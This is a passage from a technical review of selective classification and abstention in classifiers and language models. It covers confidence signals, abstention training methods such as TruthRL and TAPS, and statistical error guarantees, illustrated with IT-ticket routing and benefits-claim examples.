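If a classifier gets 70% of its cases right and ranks them all above the ones it gets wrong, it makes no mistakes up to 70% coverage. At higher coverage, some of the labels it gives must be wrong, and its accuracy on the cases it labels is 70% divided by the coverage, or 87.5% at 80% coverage. The ten-case classifier's accuracy at that coverage is 75%, which is 12.5 percentage points lower.

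Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that five sources of error together limit how large this gap can be:

| Source | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Mistakes that even the best possible labels would make, because the input leaves the answer open | Posts that split annotators 60 to 40 add 40 points |
| Approximation error | How much less often the classifier is right than the best possible labels would be | 80% right where 90% was achievable adds 10 points |
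| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by releasing the wrong cases | 88% right among the released half, when the safest half would be 95% right, adds 7 points |
| Statistical noise | Luck in the sample of test cases | Four times as many cases halve it |
| Practical slack | Incomplete training and distribution shift | Scans from a new hospital |

(The paper's formula for approximation error gives zero whenever the classifier picks the label coded 1, even if that is the worse label. The table follows the paper's description in words.)

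Together, the five amounts give an upper limit, so they can add up to more than the actual gap. They also overlap. A larger network may both choose better labels and rank them better, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap each source caused.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the breakdown mainly on images. The gap was larger for smaller networks, for photographs whose labels people disagreed about, and for images the researchers had corrupted more severely. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration in three networks of different sizes but left the gap about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changes the order of the cases.

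A perfect ranking is a harsh standard for incomplete or ambiguous inputs, because no confidence score can rank the right labels above the wrong ones when identical forms lead to different outcomes. A large gap from that ranking may therefore mean that the form is missing a question, which a better confidence score would not fix.

### Comparing systems that abstain at different rates

A single score can make almost any abstaining system look good. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. Model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Model B answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The last two rows use the penalty scores described earlier.

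| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% | B |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% | A |
| Right answers, as a share of those given | 99% | 90% | A |
| Share right minus share wrong | 4.9% | 64% | B |
| Points per 100 questions, threshold 75% | 4.8 | 48 | B |
| Points per 100 questions, threshold 95% | 4 | −80 | A |

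The first measure counts an abstention as a mistake, and the second doesn't penalize it. A penalty score explicitly sets how much an abstention counts relative to right and wrong answers, and which model scores higher depends on that setting. Model B scores higher at any threshold below about 89%.

For the agency that loses $200 per error and pays $10 per review, model A would cost $96,000 per 10,000 claims and model B $180,000. Reviewing every claim by hand would cost $100,000, so B would be worse than no classifier, even though 90% of its answers are correct.

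None of this shows which model is better at abstaining on the questions it would get wrong. B might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it is most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage, adjusting one system's threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the other.

They applied this to TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. They compared it with leaving the original model unchanged and withholding its least confident answers. Of the questions TruthRL abstained on, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. Of the answers withheld using a simple probability score, only 59.5% were wrong, but using semantic entropy raised this to 84.6%. TruthRL still made fewer mistakes at the same coverage, because the training had also made its answers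 more accurate. With a single score, that improvement would have looked like better abstention.

### Routing IT tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies the cost rule to 47,837 IT support tickets. A classifier sends each ticket to one of eight queues, such as "Hardware" or "Access", or leaves it for a person to sort. In the main analysis, a correct routing costs 0, sorting by hand costs 1 and a wrong routing costs 5. By Chow's rule, the confidence threshold should be 80%.

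The simplest classifier was logistic regression on word frequencies. These are its results on 9,567 test tickets:

| Threshold | Tickets routed | Right among those routed | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 50% | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 60% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 70% | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 80% | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 90% | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

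Gupta tried all five thresholds on a separate set of tickets and chose 60%, which had the lowest cost. On the test tickets, this threshold cut the cost by 38.1% compared with routing everything, and wrong routings fell from 15.3% of all tickets to 3.5%.

The best threshold was 60%, below the theoretical 80%, because this classifier was underconfident. The table implies that tickets with a stated confidence between 60% and 70% went to the right queue about 85% of the time, above the break-even point, and that those between 50% and 60% did so about 73% of the time, below it. Using the theoretical threshold would have raised the cost to 0.556 per ticket and lost almost a third of the saving.

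Gupta also tested four language models, each with and without solved examples in the prompt. All eight setups were badly overconfident, with calibration errors between 33% and 59%. Rescaling their stated confidence with labelled tickets cut the errors to between 1% and 5%, but the chance that a right label had a higher score than a wrong one moved by less than one percentage point in every setup.

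GPT-4o-mini with examples shows both effects. It gave every ticket a confidence of 100% and was right 46% of the time. With a threshold of 80% on the raw scores, the system would have routed every ticket, at a cost of 2.7 per ticket. Rescaling turned every score into 48%, so the system routed nothing and the cost fell to 1, the cost of sorting by hand. Rescaling prevented the loss, but because the scores were all the same, they could not be used to identify the tickets that the model had right. Six of the other setups also routed nothing after rescaling. Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples routed 19 tickets out of 1,000, all correctly, which saved 1.9%.

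The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage. They are small or dated, and they were given only the queue names and at most 24 examples, while the trained classifiers learned from 33,486 labelled tickets. A label such as "Miscellaneous" is difficult to apply without a definition.

The costs are also illustrative, and Gupta assumes that people always sort tickets correctly. Gupta tried 16 combinations of prices for logistic regression, choosing the threshold again for each. In 14 of them, abstaining on some tickets was cheaper than either routing everything or sorting everything by hand. In the other two, a wrong routing cost little or no more than sorting by hand, so there was almost nothing to gain from abstaining.

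## Choosing which cases to withhold

A threshold is useful only if the score distinguishes between cases. GPT-4o-mini gave every IT ticket the same score, so no threshold could separate them. Developers can score cases in several other ways, which differ in the resources they use and the kinds of bad input they detect.

### How each signal works

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability of the chosen label, because a classifier calculates it anyway. A language model writes a longer answer as a series of fragments, each with its own probability, so developers usually average the logarithms of these probabilities. If the two parts of "June 30" have probabilities of 90% and 40%, the average corresponds to 60%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. An answer can score low even when the model strongly favours one date, because the model may split its probability between "June 30"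 and "30 June". In a related method, developers use one short extra query to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true, then compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as replies.

Ensemble disagreement requires several separately trained classifiers. Training and running three takes about three times as much compute as one, so the method is rarely practical for large language models.

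A developer can measure how unfamiliar a case is by converting it and every training case into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together, so the score for a new case is its average distance from, say, the 100 nearest training cases. This method requires the training data, which users of commercial models don't have. The score also doesn't depend on the system's answer.

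Another approach is to ask a language model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "laid off" and "let go for lack of work" count as one. To do this, a second model checks whether two answers imply each other. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten answers split six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90, and if all ten agree, it is zero. This signal takes a lot of computation because it needs repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question in their study of TruthRL.

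Sampling is less necessary for a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Its answers already fall into groups, and if it answers without reasoning first, sampling only estimates probabilities that the developer could read directly. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons before answering or when its provider hides the probabilities.

Self-reported confidence is the number a model outputs when prompted to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. It takes a few extra words and works with any language model.

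A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden state, the long list of numbers the model computes at each step on the way to its output. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and fits the probe to predict the marks. Once fitted, the probe adds almost no computation per case. But it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and the developer should refit it whenever the model changes.

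Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of these sources adds to the others in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. They trained small predictors to tell right answers from wrong ones, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and then adding, in turn, word probabilities, the hidden state, and the contributions of individual parts of the network. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, the score rose with each addition, from 0.871 to 0.884, 0.908 and 0.910. On multiple-choice questions, all four scores were about 0.80.

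The hidden state therefore added some information on open questions, mostly about confident errors, but almost none on multiple-choice questions. Classifying with a short list of labels is more like answering multiple-choice questions, so a probe may not be worth the effort there.

### When self-reported confidence stays the same

A June 2026 experiment gives an example of an uninformative self-report. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, predict which of 300 hospital patients had acute kidney injury. They tried four prompts, some with solved examples and some with the facts that XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees, had relied on most for that patient.

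| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 49.0% | 85.6% |
| With XGBoost's main facts | 52.0% | 85.6% |
| With four solved examples | 68.3% | 93.7% |
| With both | 75.3% | 93.9% |

Given only the patient data, the model missed every patient who had kidney injury, yet its average confidence was still 86%. Its confidence rose when the prompt contained examples and otherwise hardly changed. Confidence was also a poor guide to which patients were difficult. With solved examples in the prompt, its AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

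Dasula and colleagues replaced the self-report with a second predictor, which raised the AUROC to 0.71. Its inputs included XGBoost's confidence and how much the facts Qwen listed as important differed from XGBoost's. A simpler version had the lowest calibration error, 4.3%, but its AUROC was only 0.55, so its estimates were accurate on average but nearly useless for choosing patients to review. The second predictor also has limited practical value in this case because XGBoost alone was right for 82% of the 300 patients, and Qwen with solved examples was right about only nine of the patients XGBoost got wrong.

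Self-reports can work much better than this. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Self-reported confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two signals is large. Agreement did worse partly because the models repeated some of their mistakes. All three extra samples matched the wrong answer for four of the nine errors and two of the eight.

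The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differ. Models are trained on a great deal of text about famous people and places, and may have some indication of which facts they can recall reliably. They are trained on far less text that links coded hospital records to outcomes. The studies also used different models, so this is only a guess.

Confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. With a threshold of 80%, such changes would reverse the decision to answer or abstain in 4% to 9% of cases.

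*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are consistently more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user proposes it. Some wrong answers received confidence scores close to 0% when attributed to the user and up to 60% when attributed to the model. A developer could present the model's answer as somebody else's to get a lower score, but lower scores do not necessarily rank answers better.

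*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible reason for such results. Self-reported confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The reverse was true of calibrated word probabilities. If this holds generally, a model's stated confidence mostly repeats its decision to answer or abstain, so it gives an operator little of the independent check they want on that decision.

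### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

Since models' self-reports are unreliable, one option is to train models to make more accurate ones. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026). Before training, the models' self-reports had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation on new topics was 0.73.

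That looks like a success, but Yax and colleagues found that the models had often learned to predict something else, their own consistency:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ ln(number of options))

Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability, whether or not that option is right. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88, even though the correct option has a probability of only 1%. A confidence score that rises with consistency will therefore be high on the mistakes that a threshold needs to catch.

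On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence was much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the level of a blind guess, although accuracy on many questions did.

On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test covered specialties absent from training. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also followed consistency. Across all the datasets, confidence followed consistency more closely and accuracy less closely as the questions differed more from those in training.

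The models seem to learn early on to detect how settled their own answers are, which works on any subject. Later they seem to learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, which helps only with similar ones. An agency that trained a model on old wage disputes might get good warnings about new wage disputes, but on a new type of claim it would get little more than a measure of how settled the model's answer was.

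These were small models answering without written reasoning, so larger ones may do better. But the researchers suggest there is some limit, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the two may not differ internally.

### Probes for missing information

A missing fact might be easier to detect than a false belief, because the gap is in the input. In October 2026, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tested this with probes in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which has the same title as two studies mentioned earlier. They used six open models and three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems missing a quantity, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions whose answer nobody knows.

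Probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on had an average AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98. Probes also transferred between two collections with the same kind of gap, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of reading questions.

Probes trained on one kind of gap transferred inconsistently to others. Scores for transfer between mathematics and reading ranged from 0.94 down to 0.17, depending on the model and the layer the probe read. At 0.17, a probe ranks most pairs backwards. Probes trained on one set of questions with no known answer did little better than chance on the matched mathematics problems. But those probes may partly have learned vocabulary, since a simple word count could identify the questions with no known answer almost as well (0.94), so the result doesn't prove that models represent the two kinds of gap separately.

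Probes trained on single questions had even more trouble with conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time. The team built 423 of these conversations, and the probes mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the layers where they had worked best. In at least 74% of the conversations, they classified the model's information as sufficient too early, typically by one or two messages. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but a word count did equally well.

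Better detection didn't produce much better results. When a probe prompted the model to ask a clarifying question before answering, the final success rate came within 0.08 of what perfect detection would have achieved, but it was not reliably higher than when the model answered normally. Most of the remaining problem came from how the models used the clarification. On single questions, the probe improved abstention, but a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure worked better.

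A developer should therefore try the instruction first. A probe is more attractive when there are many similar forms and someone has labelled hundreds of examples of the relevant gap. For Michigan's files, the labels might mark which ones lacked weekly wages.

### Matching the signal to the defect

Two systems can have the same error rate but withhold quite different cases. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with short simulated videos of two tiny fluid-filled sacs. The system has to decide whether a thin neck still joins them, but the neck may be faint, hidden or visible only briefly.

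Their system contains two predictors of the next frame, one that has learned how joined pairs move and one that has learned how separate pairs move. The system picks whichever explanation predicts better, and abstains if the two are nearly equal. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 3.80%, against 3.82% for an ensemble. But the share of its abstentions that fell on clips the simulator had marked as truly unclear was 4 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. When the researchers also used those marks to train the abstention step in both kinds of system, the gap grew to 28 points, while the two error rates were still almost equal.

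This difference matters if the next step is to collect more evidence, because another camera angle helps with a hidden neck but not with an ordinary mistake. However, the real-world evidence is thin, with only 11 real cases. The system answered eight correctly and abstained on the only separated pair.

The next table shows which signals can detect which defects. "Unfamiliar" includes facts the model never learned, and the decimals are AUROCs. Entries that cite no study are inferences from how the signal works.

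| Signal | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Only if the blank stays marked. Filling it in turned 69.5% into 95% in the second-job example | Yes, with soft labels. They cut calibration error from 7.0% to 1.9% for Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | Rarely. Schuster and colleagues found that seven of 13 models gave "Can't be answered" under 3% | No. Hein and colleagues proved that it can approach 100% far from the training data |
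| Ensemble disagreement | Partly. Jhawar and colleagues placed abstentions better by comparing explanations | Can't tell it from ignorance. Tomov and colleagues measured 0.50–0.51 on MAQA\* | Doubtful, since similar classifiers may favour the same side | Yes. Tomov and colleagues measured 0.85–0.87 on trivia |
| Distance from training data | No, once an ordinary-looking value fills the gap | No. A familiar form can fit two labels | No, if similar conflicts are common in training | Yes, in principle. Hein and colleagues proved that networks which score by distance become unsure far away |
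| Sample agreement, semantic entropy | Unreliable. Goloburda and colleagues found that models mostly guess the missing detail | Weak. Tomov and colleagues measured 0.52–0.67 for semantic entropy | Doubtful. Östling and Kurfalı found that models nearly always give one side only | Yes, except for repeated mistakes. Tomov and colleagues measured 0.73–0.91 on trivia |
| Self-reported confidence | Slightly. GPT-5's fell from 81% to 69% when Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answer | Not alone. One number doesn't show whether several answers are valid | Asking about conflicts works better. A model found 90% of them for Liu and colleagues | Mixed. About 0.95 on trivia for Meyer and colleagues, about 0.5 on patients for Dasula and colleagues |
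| Probe | Yes, for the kind of gap it has learned. Kamiński and colleagues measured 0.77–0.97 between mathematics sets | Weak. Tomov and colleagues measured 0.56–0.64 | Only with labelled conflicts to learn from | Partly. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence follows consistency on distant subjects |

The evidence is weakest for contradictory input, which can get the same score as an empty file. A separate check that compares the documents directly is a better choice.

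No single signal catches every kind of case that should be withheld, so a well-designed system would use several. A benefits agency could check each form for the facts the law requires, compare the claimant's and employer's statements, measure how unusual the record is, and only then apply a confidence threshold. If either of the first two checks finds a problem, the agency can tell the claimant why it withheld a decision.

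### Building abstention into the model

A developer can make "reject" one of the classifier's own outputs instead of attaching a score, a design Schuster calls merged. The training penalty is smaller for a rejection than for a wrong label, so the classifier learns to apply Chow's rule, but with the rejection penalty fixed during training. If reviews become more expensive, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

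Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that the advantage of such classifiers can come from better labels rather than better choices about which cases to reject. The same question arises for language models.

R-Tuning, an early method for language models, first runs the model on training questions and checks its answers. It then trains the model to give the reference answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model's original answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In use, an operator treats "I am unsure" as an abstention. Because the training text includes the correct answer even to questions the model got wrong, the model can learn new facts as well as when to say it is unsure.

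TruthRL uses reinforcement learning. The model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets the confidence threshold at 50%. More generally, if the chance of being right is p and abstaining earns r, answering is worthwhile when:

p > (1 + r) ÷ 2

Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the threshold from 25% to 75% and make the model abstain much more often, but it had little effect when Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions with different values of r. On trivia questions, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered 79.1% of the time with r at −0.5, 78.1% at 0 and 76.7% at 0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points.

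In a further test with another model, coverage changed abruptly as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward of −1, abstaining was worth no more than being wrong, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, even though under the rule the model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%. Higher rewards made little consistent difference. Training could make the model abstain, but it gave very little control over how often.

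### Better answers or better abstentions?

To find out where the benefit of abstention training comes from, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate into parts. For a system with coverage c:

selective risk = (original error rate ÷ c) − answering gain − [(1 − c) ÷ c] × withholding precision

The original error rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong before training, when it answers all of them. The answering gain is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. Withholding precision is the share of withheld questions that the model would have got wrong before training.

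Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 and withholds answers to 30, including 24 that it originally got wrong. Among the 70 it answers, training has corrected nine wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong. That leaves 40 − 24 − 9 + 2 = 9 errors, a selective risk of 9 ÷ 70, or 12.9%. If training had only taught the model which answers to withhold, 16 errors would have remained, a selective risk of 22.9%.

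At the same coverage, the original error rate and both fractions involving c are the same for every method that starts from the same model, so methods can differ in risk only through answering gain or withholding precision. As described earlier, TruthRL and semantic entropy, a strong confidence signal, had nearly the same withholding precision. TruthRL's answering gain averaged 5.1 percentage points, while semantic entropy has none because it withholds answers from an unchanged model. Most of TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy therefore came from better answers.

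An alternative, "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select" (TAPS), is to train a model only to answer well and leave abstention to a separate confidence score. In training, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. After training, the system releases only answers whose confidence score passes a threshold.

The experiments compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a later method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. All four methods started from the same three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used the same training questions. For each rival, the table gives both methods' error rates at the rival's coverage, averaged over the three models and three sets of factual questions.

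| Rival method | Rival's error rate | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than adding a probe to the original model. TruthRL did much better than either. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, TAPS with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That average advantage came from the one reasoning model, where TAPS's error rate was 5 points lower, while on the other two models it was slightly higher.

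The stronger argument for TAPS is that an operator can move the threshold whenever the harm from an error or the effort of a review changes, which TruthRL doesn't allow. However, accuracy training often weakened the model's own uncertainty signals, such as word probabilities and semantic entropy, most of all for Llama 3.1. A probe refitted after training held up much better, but refitting it requires labelled questions.

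All these questions tested recall of facts, as a trivia quiz does. Each had an answer and gave enough detail to identify it. The comparison therefore shows how to handle missing knowledge, but not whether TAPS would detect incomplete input, such as a document with a missing page.

Public rankings have the same restriction. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" with an easily misread definition:

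hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate excludes fully right answers, so it only describes what a model does when it fails to produce one. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong has a rate of 100%, because it never abstains. A model that gets 30 right, gets 21 wrong and abstains on 49 has a rate of 30%, although it makes more than four times as many errors. Since the questions are complete, a low rate is no evidence that a model would notice missing input.

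### Reasoning models that notice the gap and answer anyway

Reasoning models need a different kind of training, because they often identify a missing fact and then carry on. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed their reward, published in September 2026, to make a model stop at that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences scores 0.63. It scores 0.92 if it abstains after 12 sentences, and 0.13 if it invents an answer after 40.

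In principle, a model could raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. The researchers checked for this and found that the first mention stayed at about the same point or moved earlier.

Across four models, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points in the results section (14.7% in the paper's summary). Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Two simpler rewards, one that scored only whether the response was right and one that also penalised length, improved abstention too. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. The new reward's distinct benefit was shorter reasoning without the 9-point loss of accuracy that the plain length penalty caused.

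A November 2026 method needs just one training problem. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. They made a frozen copy of the model and added an instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable. The model in training saw only the problem. At every word it wrote, training moved its probabilities for the next word towards the copy's. Ten rounds of this, with 32 attempts in each, gave these results on 744 test questions:

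| Model | Method | Right on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| | Instruction only | 82.6% | 69.6% |
| | Trained on one problem | 83.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| | Instruction only | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| | Trained on one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 92.1% | 47.8% |
| | Instruction only | 90.0% | 78.7% |
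| | Trained on one problem | 89.1% | 85.9% |

The training worked better than the instruction it had copied on the two larger models, but worse on the smallest. On the larger models, it lowered scores on answerable questions by about three points. The test included history and graduate-level science, so what the models had learned applied beyond payphone problems.

A single problem can hardly teach a model to recognise every kind of gap. Li and Gu argue that the model could already detect missing information, and that training changed only whether it acted on what it detected. Their controls support this. When they restored the missing rate and trained Qwen3-4B on the complete problem, abstention stayed at 46%. Five short templates with a missing detail but no mathematics raised abstention to 77% on average.

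The choice of problem matters a lot. Li and Gu propose picking one by how strongly the model and its instructed copy disagree at the start. Among six other problems they tried, more disagreement always went with higher final accuracy, and the two with the least disagreement gave almost no benefit. But the payphone problem ranked 541st of 599 on this score and did better than the two at the top. An operator using the method would need labelled test cases, both answerable and unanswerable, to check whether the chosen problem had worked.

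## Guaranteed error rates and the conditions they need

A test on labelled cases shows how often a system was wrong in the past. It can also give an upper limit on how often the system will be wrong in future, if the operator chose the confidence threshold before the test and future cases resemble the test cases.

### No errors in 300 cases

Suppose a system with a fixed threshold answers 300 test cases and gets them all right. If its true error rate on the cases it answers is b, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − b)³⁰⁰. That is 22% for a true error rate of 0.5%, 4.9% for 1%, and 0.2% for 2%. To find the limit, the operator sets the chance to 5% and solves for b:

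(1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that an operator who calculates many limits this way will set at most 5% of them too low.

If the system makes k errors in n answers, the limit is the b that solves:

sum, over j from 0 to k, of (n choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = 0.05

Here "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. One error in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

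Only answered cases count toward the upper limit on the error rate, so a system that answers 30% of files needs about 1,000 labelled files to produce 300 answers. If it answered only 30 files and got them all right, the limit would be 9.5%. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a paper by Abdaljalil and colleagues on scientific claims, also warns that error estimates become unstable when a system answers very few cases. It uses a simpler and looser formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would give a limit of 7.8% even if all 300 answers were correct.

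### Trying many thresholds

An operator who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one that made no errors can't use the same calculation, because a bad threshold may have passed by luck. If all 20 had a true error rate of about 1% and each were tested on a separate set of 300 cases, the chance that at least one would make no errors is about 64%. Thresholds tested on the same cases tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

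The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds, so each of the 20 gets 0.25%. The limit for 300 clean cases rises to 2%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 600.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built this correction into an automatic search. Their method sorts the labelled cases by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. If the error limit meets the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the range each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps, so each step gets a thirteenth of the permitted chance of failure, which they set at 0.1% in total. These are some of their results on photographs that the search had not used:

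| Task | Error target | Share answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, five guesses allowed | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

The proof has a gap because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, while the search picks each one after seeing earlier results on the same cases. A safer correction would count every threshold the search could have reached, up to 5,000. For error-free cases, that would require about 60% more data.

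*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid the Bonferroni correction. The operator fixes an order for the thresholds beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, tests them one by one, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The paper's ImageNet example uses 1,001 thresholds. With that many, a 1% limit at 95% confidence would require nearly 1,000 error-free answers under Bonferroni, while testing in order still requires about 300.

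One unlucky failure early in the search can end it even when much looser thresholds would have been safe. The strictest thresholds are also the hardest to approve, because they leave the fewest answers to test. The operator can start the search at several points in the order, but each start then gets only a share of the 5%.

Another option is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes both this method and the Bonferroni correction for a system that checks mathematical answers. Splitting the data needs no correction, but the guarantee fails if any information from the second set influences the choice of threshold.

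A low error limit is of little use if the system rarely answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore gives simultaneous guarantees for the error rate, the share of cases answered and the overall benefit, even when the operator has tuned two thresholds on the data.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

All the limits so far hold for the threshold the operator actually uses, except for a small chance of failure. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, because it keeps the error rate below the target only on average over all the samples of labelled cases the operator might have drawn. A particular sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose.

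The original version of conformal risk control required an error measure that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. The error rate among answered cases can increase, as it did in the ten-case example when a confident mistake remained. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases by measuring how much the result changes when one labelled case is removed. The operator then lowers the target by an allowance for this instability.

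On ImageNet, with 1,000 labelled photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, the allowance was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just under 90% without the allowance and just over 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative, and its results varied more from sample to sample. However, the allowance is estimated by resampling the data, and Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is reliable.

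An agency that sets one threshold and uses it for a year should probably prefer the stronger guarantee, because it doesn't benefit from the good thresholds that other samples would have produced.

### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe. With 99 labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and a target of missing the right label at most 10% of the time, it works as follows:

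1. Score each labelled case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If it gave the correct label 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, the position is (number of cases + 1) × 90%, rounded up. Suppose this score is 0.80.
3. For a new case, keep every label that would score 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

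| Layoff | Resignation | Dismissal | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 5% | Layoff |
| 55% | 40% | 5% | Layoff or resignation |
| 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

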